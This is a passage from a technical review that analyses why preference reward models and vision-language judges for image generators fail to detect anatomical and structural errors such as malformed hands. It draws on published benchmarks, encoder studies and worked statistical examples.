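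| Face free of errors? | 57.6% | 0.113 | 0.031 |
| Face free of serious errors? | 91.6% | 0.132 | 0.077 |
| Hands perfect? | 90.2% | −0.015 | 0.072 |
| Hands essentially correct? | 25.8% | 0.059 | 0 |
| Hands free of obvious errors? | 38.0% | 0.066 | 0 |
| Hands free of serious errors? | 77.3% | 0.048 | 0 |
| Main subject prominent? | 86.3% | 0.210 | 0.131 |
| Main subject not unclear? | 77.8% | 0.258 | 0.070 |
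| Image very rich? | 80.4% | 0.084 | 0.056 |
| Image rich? | 65.8% | 0.138 | 0.044 |
| Image not monotonous? | 77.0% | 0.271 | 0.211 |
| Image not empty? | 99.7% | 0.205 | 0.583 |
| Image shows the prompt? | not given | 0.297 | 2.354 |

The questions on each topic are graded, so adding up their weights gives the score difference between the worst and best case. For bodies the total is 0.167. If two images differed only in that one had a completely correct body and the other had serious body errors, the fitted model would predict that 54% of people choose the correct one. For hands the total is 0.072, which gives 52%. Even if one image had the best answers on bodies, faces and hands and the other had the worst on all three, the model would predict that only 59% of people choose the better one.

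Richness has a total weight of 0.894, which gives 71%. But most of that comes from the question about empty images, and few generated images are likely to be empty. Going from a monotonous image to a very rich one adds only 0.311, slightly less than the 0.347 for all the anatomy questions combined. Prompt match, which is scored by another model, VQAScore, counts for far more than either. If that score enters the formula as a number between 0 and 1, a difference of about 0.15 would cancel out the whole difference in anatomy.

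These weights don't directly measure how much voters care about hands, because the model was poor at judging them. It answered two of the four questions about hands correctly less than half the time. Its 25.8% on "essentially correct" could come from answering "yes" almost every time, if only about a quarter of the hands were essentially correct, and its 90.2% on "perfect" could come from nearly always answering "no". When the answers are this unreliable, a regression will show little connection between them and the votes, even if voters care a great deal about hands.

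The questions about serious errors in bodies and faces give a fairer comparison, because the model answered them correctly more than 90% of the time. Their correlations with preference are 0.121 and 0.132, about half the 0.284 for avoiding blur, which the model judged with 88.9% accuracy. Part of this difference may be due to how common each fault is, since a rare fault can't correlate strongly with votes overall, however much people dislike it. Avoiding a fragmented look has a correlation of 0.288 and a weight of 0.115, and some badly malformed bodies may also count as fragmented.

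The evidence therefore supports a modest effect of serious bodily errors on these votes, but provides very little information about hands. It also shows that a reward model can predict votes well while giving hands almost no weight. VisionReward does this, and Xu, Huang and colleagues report that its accuracy on HPD v2's test votes is 81.7%, close to HPS v2's 83.3%.

### Whether more votes would be enough

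One could argue that reward models should learn anatomy from a large enough collection of votes, because people do care about it. Some evidence supports this. The body and face questions in VisionReward correlate positively with preference, as does anatomy in other human ratings. Random differences in colour or pose also average out over many votes. With the 100 relevant votes in the worked example, the 65% share is only three standard errors above an even split. With the same proportions, 5 million votes would include 500,000 relevant ones, enough to estimate the share to within about 0.13 percentage points.

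The published results on larger datasets measure general preference, not anatomy, so they don't show whether more data makes a reward model better at detecting malformed hands. When Xu and colleagues increased ImageReward's training data from 1,000 to 8,000 prompts, its accuracy rose from 63.1% to 65.1%. Ban and colleagues trained the Arena reward model on up to 5.6 million pairs and used it, along with other rewards, to tune a generator. The tuned generator's win rate against the original, as judged by a vision-language model, rose from 53.7% with 10,000 pairs to 64.2% with the full set. Ban and colleagues say that preference rewards remain "largely blind" to properties that are sparse in the votes, though their examples concern following the prompt. Training the FLUX generator directly on ordinary ranked pairs barely changed its rate of anatomical errors.

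More votes also can't make a reward model give hands more weight than the voters did. Suppose a malformed hand lowers an image's score by 1, so that voters would choose the image with the sound hand 73% of the time if nothing else differed. In ordinary pairs, other features differ too. If their combined effect follows the normal model from the previous section, with a standard deviation of 2, voters will choose the image with the sound hand only about 65% of the time, as in the worked example.

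With unlimited votes, a model that could detect both the hand and the other features would learn the correct penalty of 1. It would still score the malformed image higher whenever that image was better by more than 1 in other ways. This would happen in about 31% of pairs in a test with separately generated images, so the model's accuracy would be about 69%, even though it had learned the voters' preferences perfectly. ImageReward's accuracy on the 202 pairs was 68%. The match is a coincidence of the chosen numbers, but the example shows that a mediocre result on such a test doesn't always mean a model has failed to learn from its data.

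The penalty would have to be 3 to reach 93% in the same example. Voters would then choose the sound hand 95 times out of 100 when nothing else differed. If the original voters don't feel that strongly, collecting more of their votes won't help. Developers would need to change what they ask annotators to judge, or train on a separate signal for structural errors.

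## How image encoders and object detectors lose structural detail

A reward model cannot learn to penalise a sixth finger if its representation of the image contains no usable information about that finger, even if the votes it is trained on are perfect. Most preference reward models shrink the image and then compress it heavily before computing a score, and structural detail can be lost at several points in this process. PickScore is a convenient example because its design is simple and public.

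### One image through PickScore

The PickScore page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, tells users to prepare images with the settings of a CLIP encoder called ViT-H/14. A configuration file for that encoder, also on Hugging Face, sets the input at 224 by 224 pixels and the patch size at 14 by 14. Wu and colleagues started HPS v2 from a ViT-H/14 too, so its input is very probably the same size. A square image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels then goes through five steps:

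1. **Shrinking.** The image becomes 224 pixels wide, so each new pixel replaces about 21 old ones.
2. **Cutting.** The encoder divides the small image into 16 rows of 16 patches, 256 in all, and turns each patch into a vector of 1,280 numbers.
3. **Encoding.** In each of 32 layers, every patch's vector takes in information from the others. An extra vector, which belongs to no patch, collects information from all of them.
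4. **Pooling.** The encoder keeps only the extra vector and reduces it to 1,024 numbers.
5. **Comparison.** The score is the dot product of this image vector with the prompt's text vector, times a constant.

In a full-length picture of the waving woman, her hand might be 100 pixels wide. Shrinking the image reduces the hand to about 22 pixels, or one and a half patches, and a 15-pixel finger to about 3 pixels. A 4-pixel gap between two fingers becomes less than one pixel wide, so separate fingers and fused ones may differ only by a faint line, and no later step can restore the lost detail.

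In a close-up, the same hand might be 400 pixels wide. After the image is shrunk, the hand would still span more than six patches, and each finger would be about 13 pixels wide. Shrinking is therefore a good explanation for missed fingers in wide shots but not in close-ups.

Cutting need not lose anything, because a patch holds only 588 numbers (14 × 14 pixels in three colours) and its vector has room for 1,280. Pooling is a much tighter squeeze. A simplified version treats the pooled vector as a weighted average of the patch vectors:

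pooled vector = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where the weights aᵢ add up to 1

If an image encoder averages 256 patch vectors with equal weights, and a sixth finger changes two of them by Δ, the pooled vector changes by 2Δ/256, or about 0.8% of Δ. A change in lighting that shifted all 256 by Δ would change the pooled vector 128 times as much.

But a real encoder learns unequal weights, and its layers spread information about the hand to other patches before pooling. If the two faulty patches had a combined weight of 0.2, the pooled vector would move by a fifth of Δ, easily enough to detect. Pooling hides a small fault only if putting weight on it did not lower the encoder's training loss.

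The comparison step can hide a fault that survives pooling. With T for the constant, the formula that Kirstain and colleagues use gives this difference between two images A and B for the same prompt:

score(A) − score(B) = T × text vector · (image vector of A − image vector of B)

Only the part of the difference between the image vectors that lies along the text vector affects the score. The vectors for the five-fingered and six-fingered hands could be clearly different and still get equal scores if that difference were at right angles to the text vector. ImageReward doesn't have this particular restriction, because its score isn't a dot product of separate image and text vectors.

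### Why caption matching gives little reason to count fingers

The encoder was trained on captions before it was trained on votes. In each training step, CLIP receives a batch of images with their captions, and the loss falls when each image's vector moves closer to its own caption's vector and further from the other captions' vectors. Encoding a feature of the image lowers the loss only if that feature helps to pick out the right caption.

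A photograph might have the caption "woman waving at sunset". The caption fits equally well whether her hand has five fingers or six, and it's very unlikely that another caption in the batch mentions a six-fingered hand. Learning to tell the two hands apart therefore doesn't lower the encoder's training loss. Higher resolution would make the extra finger clearer in the input, but detecting it still wouldn't lower the loss.

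Captions sometimes mention numbers, but not reliably. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) suggests that captions of natural photographs rarely give a number when there are more than five or six objects, because counting them is tedious. People have even less reason to state the number of fingers on an ordinary hand.

Several studies have tested what the encoders retain about counts. In *Can CLIP Count Stars?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew images with different numbers of randomly placed circles and found only small distances between their vectors in nine CLIP models. They attribute this to the shortage of captions with numbers and to the training objective, which pulls every picture of circles towards the word "circles" however many there are.

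A small distance between two images' vectors is weak evidence that the encoder lost information. Pictures of circles on a plain background are alike in almost every respect, so their vectors should be close. The small difference between them can still be consistent enough for a trained classifier to use.

*Open-world Text-specified Object Counting* (2023) comes closer to testing this by training a counting model on top of several frozen image encoders. The model generally counted better with an encoder trained to reconstruct missing patches than with three CLIP encoders. This fits the caption-matching argument, because reconstruction training favours encoding where things are and how many there are. However, the better encoder had also been trained to reconstruct images from the counting dataset, which gave it an advantage unrelated to captions.

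The most careful of these experiments suggests that CLIP's image vectors hold more information than its caption-matching scores show. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) used computer-drawn scenes with two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere. When choosing between the right caption and one with the colours swapped, CLIP was correct 56% of the time on one set of scenes and 50% and 51% on two others. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to name the colour of a given object from the frozen image vector alone. On combinations absent from its training data, the probe was correct 96% of the time on the first set, where guessing among eight colours would give 12%.

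As a check, Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders that recorded which colours were present but not which object had which colour. Probes on those image vectors reached only 66%, so the 96% isn't just a result of having many dimensions to fit. They then used captions with swapped attributes to learn a linear adjustment to the text vectors, which improved CLIP's choices on several benchmarks without changing the encoders. The image vector therefore contained the information, but its dot product with the original text vector did not capture it.

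Encoders trained on captions can also preserve the layout of parts. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) introduces pairs of images made from the same patches, arranged to depict different objects. A model passes only if it classifies both images correctly, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The three best encoders were DINOv2, which learns from images alone, and EVA-CLIP and SigLIP2, which learn from captions. Encoders trained on class labels did worse, even when their general accuracy was similar.

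This counts against any claim that caption matching destroys the arrangement of parts. But captions name objects, and in the anagrams the arrangement determines what the object is, so caption training encourages the encoder to preserve it, whereas a hand with a sixth finger is still called a hand. The coloured objects in the other study are also far larger than a finger in a wide shot, and captions tend to mention colours. The argument that caption training loses structural detail is therefore most convincing for faults that don't change what people would call the object, and neither experiment tested those.

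### Rich detail and the match with the prompt

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, make a related argument about detail in general. They split the information in an image v into the part it shares with the text t and everything else:

I(v) = I(v; t) + I(v | t)

They then approximate the CLIP score as

CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v; t) / √(I(t) × I(v))

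Suppose the text contains 10 units of information. A plain image shares 9 of them and has 10 more of its own, so its score is 9/√(10 × 19), or about 0.65. A richer image shares 9.5 units and has 30 of its own, so its score is 9.5/√(10 × 39.5), or about 0.48. The richer image matches the text slightly better but scores lower because most of its content isn't in the text.

To test this, Ba and colleagues had language models write more detailed versions of 800 short prompts. Six generators made images from both sets of prompts. With every generator, average scores from CLIP, ImageReward, HPS v2 and PickScore were lower for the images from the detailed prompts, while Aesthetic Score, which ignores the prompt, was higher. The table shows two of the generators. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the other image had won an original Pick-a-Pic vote.

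| Scorer | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, short → detailed prompt | FLUX.1-dev, short → detailed prompt | Detailed-prompt image beats Pick-a-Pic winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.340 → 0.326 | 0.333 → 0.326 | 52.8% |
| ImageReward | 0.955 → 0.914 | 0.982 → 0.967 | 58.0% |
| HPS v2 | 0.277 → 0.276 | 0.279 → 0.278 | 71.6% |
| PickScore | 22.034 → 22.012 | 22.021 → 21.899 | 75.4% |
| Aesthetic Score | 6.555 → 6.780 | 6.642 → 6.846 | 77.8% |

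The drops are small for the models trained on votes. For a gap of 0.022, PickScore predicts that 50.5% of people would choose the plainer image, and for a gap of 0.122, 53%. In the separate test, PickScore gave the richer image the higher score three times out of four. The two results are compatible because the richer images in that test came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and the Pick-a-Pic winners came from much older generators. PickScore could have been responding to the better generator.

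The same difference casts doubt on the team's replacement scorer, which ranked the richer image first in 100% of these pairs. Its training labels gave every Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large image a perfect score, so it could have achieved this result by learning to recognise that generator's look. A study with ten annotators and 300 prompts gave the project as a whole some support. The annotators preferred images from a generator tuned with one of the new scorers to those from the untuned generator 71% of the time.

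The formula is also more of an analogy than a derivation. Ba and colleagues don't prove that a dot product between two learned vectors behaves like a ratio of information quantities. Training on votes can also change the vectors in ways the formula doesn't describe.

The argument explains why a reward model might ignore structural errors better than it explains why one would rank images wrongly because of them. A sixth finger adds a tiny amount to I(v | t) and leaves I(v; t) unchanged, so the predicted score barely changes. A well-drawn ring on a finger would have much the same effect, because the formula has no term for whether the extra content is correct. Ba and colleagues did not test anatomy.

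### Detectors and text readers as rewards

Object detectors have a different training goal from image encoders, but they also lose structural detail. Developers train them to find a chair from any angle, in bad light or half hidden behind a table, so they learn to give the same answer despite large changes in visible shape, including a bent leg. The reward then measures only whether the detector recognises the chair. This is why Grounding DINO and the prompt-matching model ORM tied so often on the 202 pairs.

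Text readers provide a much more precise demonstration, because a character has a known correct form. Malformed letters are not structural errors as defined here, but the mechanism carries over. Developers who want a generator to write legibly often run optical character recognition (OCR) on its images and compute

reward = 1 − (edit distance / length of the requested text)

where the edit distance is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn the recognised text into the requested text. Suppose the prompt asks for a sign reading COFFEE, and one F in the picture has a stray third bar. If the reader reported that character as malformed, the distance would be 1 and the reward 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. An ordinary reader outputs COFFEE, so the distance is 0 and the reward is a perfect 1.

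*TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu et al., 2026) attributes this to readers relying on their knowledge of language, so they output the likely word in place of the damaged one. It also finds that readers skip blurred or distorted regions. Skipping should raise the reward when the prompt didn't ask for the illegible text, such as a smear of false lettering under the sign. If the requested word is illegible, skipping it correctly lowers the reward.

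Zhu and colleagues tested how well existing models flag malformed characters in generated images. They counted a model as correct on an image if the number of characters it flagged was close to the true number. On English text, three OCR systems had a recall of zero, meaning they caught none of the malformed characters. This is not very surprising, because OCR systems are built only to output characters. The results for general VLMs are more informative, because their prompts asked them to find malformed characters. GPT-5 had a recall of 0.15, and Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, had a recall of 0.017. On Chinese text, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly recognised 94% of the well-formed characters but had a recall of 0.008 on malformed ones.

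The team then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on about 1.4 million samples. Roughly half came from generated images in which people had marked the malformed characters. The rest were synthetic, mostly containing characters that a program had damaged by deleting, swapping or inserting strokes. Recall on English rose from 0.017 to 0.969. Precision was 0.777, so a little over a fifth of the model's positive results were wrong.

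An OCR model that overlooks structural errors in characters can still provide a useful reward, at least at first. When Zhu and colleagues trained the FLUX.1-dev generator with an ordinary OCR reward, the share of malformed characters on their English test fell from 32.8% to 2.4%. OCR models often misread badly malformed letters, so the reward penalises them indirectly. With the TextPecker reward, which combines text accuracy with a direct penalty for malformed characters, the share was 1.2%. The same fine-tuned model supplied the TextPecker reward and measured the result, so the difference between 2.4% and 1.2% needs an independent check.

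### PickScore and a checker of prompt composition

For a larger comparison in *CAST*, Yu and Lu (2026) scored 307,772 images from four recent open generators with both PickScore and GenEval 2. GenEval 2 splits each prompt into 3 to 10 small claims about objects, counts, attributes, actions and positions, and a VLM checks each claim separately. One prompt describes five striped monkeys in front of three pink cows to the left of four clocks.

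The two scorers agreed on the better image in only 52.5% to 56.7% of same-prompt pairs, depending on the generator. If the score differences follow a joint normal distribution, agreement equals 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is their correlation. The reported range then implies a correlation between about 0.08 and 0.21.

Yu and Lu call this blindness to structural correctness, but by "structural" they mean whether the image matches the composition described in the prompt. If the prompt asks for five monkeys, an image of four well-formed monkeys fails their check, while an image of five can pass even if one has a fused arm. The result therefore isn't direct evidence about anatomy. It does fit the encoder studies, because CLIP's comparison of image and text is weak on counts and on matching attributes to objects.

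Low agreement also doesn't prove that PickScore is wrong when it disagrees with GenEval 2. Its training data came from people who also cared about light and colour, and two pictures that satisfy a prompt equally well may get different GenEval 2 scores only because of the checker's errors.

Yu and Lu also object that PickScore's values are bunched together on these generators, with a standard deviation under 5% of the mean, compared with 18% to 23% for GenEval 2. But PickScore has no natural zero, so a percentage of its mean has little meaning. GRPO also subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so squeezing all the scores into a narrower range barely changes the training signal. The bunching matters only if the small differences that remain are mostly noise. PickScore's low agreement with GenEval 2 is some evidence that they are mostly noise for composition.

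### Encoder or labels

Resolution is the only one of these causes that no labels could fix, because a reward model can't learn to penalise fused fingers if the shrunken image no longer shows whether they are fused. But resolution can't explain why PickScore did no better than always answering "tie" on bodies with missing or extra limbs, since a 300-pixel arm is still 66 pixels long after shrinking, or nearly five patches.

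For faults of that size, the training signal is the more likely cause. Fine-tuning PickScore on ratings of bodies improved its results with no change in input size or network design. For letters, TextPecker's jump in recall is stronger evidence of this. It shows that the network's design wasn't preventing higher recall. But the fine-tuning may also have changed the image encoder, so the jump doesn't show that the original encoder already held the information.

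The two causes also reinforce each other. PickScore and HPS v2 each had preference training on 512,000 examples (4,000 steps of 128), less than one pass through either dataset. Wu and colleagues trained only the last 20 layers of HPS v2's image encoder, so the first 12 of a standard ViT-H/14's 32 layers stayed as caption training left them. With so little training, a reward model will mostly reweight features the encoder already has. It is unlikely to learn a new feature for counting fingers from votes that only weakly reflect errors in hands.

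Newer reward models don't isolate the effect of the image encoder, because their developers changed several things at once. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues replaced CLIP with the VLM Qwen2-VL-7B, trained all of its parameters, and used new preference data. HPSv3's ranking of image generators correlates with the human ranking at 0.94, compared with 0.87 for HPS v2. Any improvement on malformed images could come from either the new network or the new preference data.

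A linear probe like the one used by Koishigarina and colleagues could show whether PickScore misses malformed hands because of its preference training, pooling or low input resolution. Researchers would freeze PickScore's encoder and train the probe to tell sound hands from malformed ones, using pairs of images that differ only in the hand. They would need to inpaint the sound hands too, so that the probe couldn't rely on traces of editing. If the probe succeeded on the pooled vector while PickScore's own scores stayed near chance, the information would be present and the preference training would have failed to use it. If the probe failed on the pooled vector but succeeded on the separate patch vectors, pooling would have discarded the information. If it failed on both but succeeded once the researchers cropped and enlarged the hand before encoding, the resolution would be too low, and better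 labels for the same 224-pixel input would not help.

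## Vision-language models as judges of structure

A developer can ask a VLM whether a hand is malformed, which is impossible with PickScore or HPS. A VLM also needs no preference votes to judge images, so it isn't necessarily limited by the weak signal about anatomy in those votes. Some recent VLMs detect most obvious structural errors, but they also report errors in images that have none. Several large models report almost no errors.

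### How a VLM becomes a scorer

The simplest method is to show the VLM one image and ask for a rating. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) asked VLMs to rate how pleasing an image was from 1 to 10. Another method is to show two images and ask which is better. Parthasarathy and colleagues allowed five answers to this question, from "first image significantly better" to "second image significantly better". Image order can change the result, as it did for InternVL-Chat in MJ-Bench, so running each comparison in both orders is safer.

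The last method uses the probabilities behind the answer. Before a VLM writes a word, it assigns a probability to every word it could write next. A developer can ask "Is this hand correctly formed?" and compute

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Suppose a VLM is asked whether the anatomy in a portrait is correct, and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.94 for a portrait with a five-fingered hand and 0.81 for one with a six-fingered hand. Its written answer would be "yes" for both, because that answer only shows which side of 0.5 the probability falls on. A VLM can therefore fail to report a defect in writing and still rank the two images correctly by probability.

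### SalArt-VQA

Zhang and colleagues built SalArt-VQA to test whether VLMs can detect an obvious defect and also say what and where it is. The benchmark has 950 images:

- 356 defective images straight from a generator, mostly chosen by hand from about 13,000 candidates
- 119 generated images in which an inpainting model spoiled one part of a body
- the 119 originals of those images, from before the inpainting
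- 356 real photographs with content similar to the first group

The four questions are whether the image contains an obvious defect, which part is defective, which box contains the defect, and which description fits it. The last three offer four candidates and "none of these", which is the right answer for photographs and unspoiled originals. The yes/no question is left out for the originals because they may have other small flaws, which leaves 3,681 questions in total. The VLM answers each question without seeing its earlier answers.

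Three human raters answered all four questions correctly on every defective image and on 99.5% of the photographs. The table shows 7 of the 20 VLMs. The third column of figures is the average of the first two.

| Model | Defective images flagged | Photographs cleared | Average | All four answers right on defective images | All three answers right on originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.37% | 50.28% | 74.8% | 53.26% | 0.00% |
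| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.37% | 93.26% | 88.3% | 32.63% | 0.00% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 86.32% | 68.26% | 77.3% | 33.26% | 0.00% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.58% | 100.00% | 73.8% | 11.79% | 0.84% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.26% | 96.63% | 64.9% | 12.63% | 0.00% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.63% | 100.00% | 52.3% | 1.89% | 20.17% |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.42% | 100.00% | 50.2% | 0.21% | 84.87% |

The average is also the accuracy a judge would have in a test that paired defective images with photographs, if it preferred the image it didn't flag and ties counted as half. By this measure GPT-5.4 is barely better than guessing, because it flags almost no images. Gemini 3.1 Pro finds almost every defect but also flags half of the photographs.

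Larger models don't do consistently better. The standard version of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL flagged 1.5% of the defective images, compared with 18.3% for the 30-billion-parameter model. In the newer Qwen3.5 family, the larger model flagged more.

### Sensitivity and false alarms

A simple model from signal detection theory helps to separate how well a judge can tell defective images from sound ones and how readily it answers "yes". Suppose that each image gives the judge some amount of evidence for a defect, and it answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold c. If the evidence follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for photographs and on d for defective images, then

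share of defective images flagged = Φ(d − c)

share of photographs cleared = Φ(c)

Lowering c catches more defects and causes more false alarms. Only a larger d improves both rates at once.

These formulas give d ≈ 2.5 for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but c ≈ 0 for Pro and c ≈ 1.5 for Flash Lite. So the two models seem to separate defective images from photographs about equally well, but Pro answers "yes" much more readily. With Flash Lite's threshold, Pro would flag about 84% of the defective images and clear 93% of the photographs. Gemma-4-31B has a d of about 1.6, and Qwen3.5-397B about 1.4.

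The formula gives no exact d for a model that never raised a false alarm, but zero false alarms in 356 photographs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.8%. At that rate, d would be about 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.7 for GPT-5.4, and a lower rate would make both values higher. Claude Opus 4.6 may therefore separate the two groups as well as the Gemini models do, with a much stricter threshold. GPT-5.4's low detection rate does not show that it cannot detect defects.

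The best threshold depends on how common defects are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images are defective and these rates carry over. Gemini 3.1 Pro would flag 99 defective images and about 447 sound ones, so more than four in five of its flags would be wrong. Flash Lite would flag 83 defective images and about 61 sound ones. Claude Opus 4.6 would flag 48 images, all defective. False alarms also matter for measurement, since researchers use Gemini 3 Pro, a close relative of Gemini 3.1 Pro, as a benchmark judge.

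These rates probably won't carry over to a generator's output, however, because the defect-free images in the yes/no test are all real photographs. The prompt includes an instruction to treat any image the VLM judges to be a photograph as free of defects. A VLM can therefore answer "no" correctly just by recognising a photograph, without checking the hands. The same instruction can lower the detection rate, because a VLM that mistakes a generated image for a photograph is supposed to answer "no".

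Results on the unspoiled originals suggest that this happens. Claude Opus 4.6 answered all four questions correctly on 96.35% of photographs, but it correctly rejected all the proposed defects on only one of the 119 originals. The questions may encourage this error by asking which option best captures the most obvious defect, but the human raters still rejected all the proposed defects on 99.16% of the originals. GLM-4.6V did much better on the originals than the other VLMs in the table, but mostly because it almost never reports a defect in any image.

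### Right flags for the wrong reasons

Gemini 3.1 Pro missed only 0.6% of the defective images on the yes/no question. It flagged another 18.9% but chose the wrong description, and on 27.2% it chose the right description but the wrong part or box. A wrong location may not matter to a developer who only needs a yes/no filter, but it matters more if the judge is flagging something other than the real defect, because repairing the defect might leave the score unchanged.

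The errors vary between models. At least one of the 20 VLMs answered all four questions correctly on 327 of the 475 defective images, well above the best single model's 53.26%. Zhang and colleagues also break down the share of images with four right answers by type of defect:

| Model | Implausible body layout | Merged or disconnected parts | Locally warped part | Physics, reflections or text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
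| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 62.4% | 42.4% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 20.3% | 45.6% | 22.0% | 38.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 35.0% | 34.4% | 25.4% | 51.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.7% | 13.6% | 20.3% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 12.6% | 13.6% | 5.1% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.1% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 7.7% |

Four of the six models do best on the last category, which contains no structural errors. The same four do worst on locally warped parts, while Claude Opus 4.6 does best on them. Some of these differences may be noise, because the percentages are consistent with only 59 images with warped parts and 39 in the last category. The breakdown has no column for wrong counts, so it doesn't show how well these models detect a sixth finger.

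### Human ratings and rendered bodies

The study by Parthasarathy and colleagues compares VLMs with people on anatomy in two ways. For the first, more than 40 AI researchers each compared about 30 pairs of images from open generators, with one rater per pair. They chose the better image overall and on six attributes, including anatomy and artifacts. The instructions defined anatomy to include the shape of objects, so this attribute covers structural errors in general. The instructions defined artifacts as sparkles and unrendered patches, and explicitly excluded deformed objects.

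Overall preference correlated strongly with every attribute except object adherence, which measures whether the objects from the prompt are present. In VisionReward, correct bodies and faces correlated only weakly with preference. The rating method may explain the difference, because a model judged the anatomy in that study, while here the same person gave all seven ratings at once. A rater who liked an image may have rated its anatomy more generously, and good generators tend to produce images that are better in several ways. The strong correlation therefore doesn't prove that anatomy decided the raters' choices.

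GPT-4o's ratings of the same pairs correlated with the human ratings at 0.40 for anatomy, 0.50 for object adherence and 0.46 overall, compared with 0.50 overall for PickScore. Anatomy was GPT-4o's third-best attribute of the six, so it was not especially bad at comparing anatomy in ordinary pairs. A model's agreement with humans on anatomy could partly come from a general impression of quality. This is more plausible for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose anatomy ratings were closely tied to its aesthetic ratings, than for GPT-4o, whose attribute ratings were only weakly related to each other.

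The second test removes most differences in image quality. Parthasarathy and colleagues used SKEL, a 3D model of the human body with adjustable joints, to render 50,000 bodies from a fixed camera, half of them with abnormal joint settings. They asked VLMs whether each body in a test set was anatomically correct, and had a person judge a random subset. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Judge | Accuracy |
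|---|---|
| Human evaluator | 78.2% |
| Best fine-tuned LLaVA model | 57.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 51.6% |
| Pixtral 12B | 51.2% |
| LLaVA before this fine-tuning | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.7% |

All the commercial models date from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. The test also covers only badly bent joints, not extra fingers or fused limbs. Even the human evaluator was wrong on more than a fifth of the images. Some abnormal joint settings may look normal from a fixed viewpoint.

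The 57.6% is probably partly luck, because it is the highest score among about 50 fine-tuned variants. That variant's training mix contained no rendered bodies, and four variants trained with 20% rendered bodies reached only 51.0% to 53.0%. The same general approach raised accuracy on the composition test to 91.2%, so fine-tuning could teach LLaVA some visual tasks but not this one.

A common error was to label valid but dynamic poses, such as kicking a football or running, as anatomically impossible. Parthasarathy and colleagues then asked the VLMs to write out the joint angles before answering. The researchers describe the angles as reasonable, but accuracy remained at 46% for the Gemini and GPT models and 54% for Claude.

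They attribute the failure to image encoders trained on captions, which favour naming objects over spatial reasoning. The fine-tuning results fit this explanation, since that training updated the language model and its connection to the encoder but apparently not the encoder itself. The joint-angle results fit it less well, because if the angles really were reasonable, the encoder had passed on the necessary information and the VLM failed to turn it into a correct verdict.

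### Counting the expected number

VLMs may also miss extra or missing parts because they answer with the usual number instead of counting. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vision Language Models are Biased* by asking five VLMs, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, how many legs were on each of 91 animals shown with one leg too many. The VLMs answered every question correctly on unmodified images of familiar subjects, but with the extra leg, their accuracy was 1.01% on birds and 2.50% on mammals.

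Across seven kinds of altered image, including logos, flags and chessboards, 75.7% of the VLMs' answers matched the usual answer for the unaltered version. Changing the resolution made little difference. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, which suggests that the background had encouraged the VLMs to give the usual answer.

A more recent test found a smaller but still large effect. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 VLMs, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 554 pairs of images that differ only in the number of one part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. The models answered multiple-choice questions, and their average accuracy was 91.6% on normal images and 49.5% on altered ones. Human accuracy, based on the majority answer of 25 people per image, was 98.9% and 97.5%.

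The VLMs gave the usual number in 77% of their errors on altered images. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have given about 33%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal images, 96.9%, but only 47.5% on altered ones, where Gemma-4-31B, an open model, reached 64.6%. High accuracy on normal images is therefore a poor guide to whether a VLM counts what is in the image.

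VLMs gave the usual number of parts for 64% to 67% of images with parts removed, compared with 22% to 36% of images with parts added. If this carries over to hands, a VLM judge will miss a four-fingered hand more often than a six-fingered one. But Alzahrani and colleagues report results by category of subject, such as insects or flags, with no separate result for human fingers.

The rise from 1% or 2% to about 50% doesn't measure progress between 2025 and 2026, because the images and question formats differ. Counting parts on request also differs from noticing an error unprompted, because a judge asked a general question about defects has to decide which parts to count. Claude Sonnet 5 came out in June 2026, and there appears to be no published test of how well models released since then judge structural errors.

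### Encoder, expectation or threshold

Alzahrani and colleagues argue that VLMs often have the visual evidence for the right count but underuse it. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the parts to be counted received 35% more attention, the weight a model gives to each piece of its input, when the answer was right. The team then tried several ways to reduce reliance on the usual number:

| Change | Models tested | Gain in accuracy on altered images |
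|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the parts to be counted | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Warn that some images are digitally altered | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Turn on step-by-step reasoning | 4 | 3.8 points |
| Increase attention to the parts to be counted | 14 | 3.3 points |

These gains support the argument, but each is small compared with the 42-point gap between normal and altered images. The attention result is also a best case, because the team marked the relevant regions by hand and kept the best of 12 settings for each model. Most of the gap remains unexplained. The VLMs may still rely on prior knowledge of normal images despite these interventions, or their encoders may not represent the altered parts well enough.

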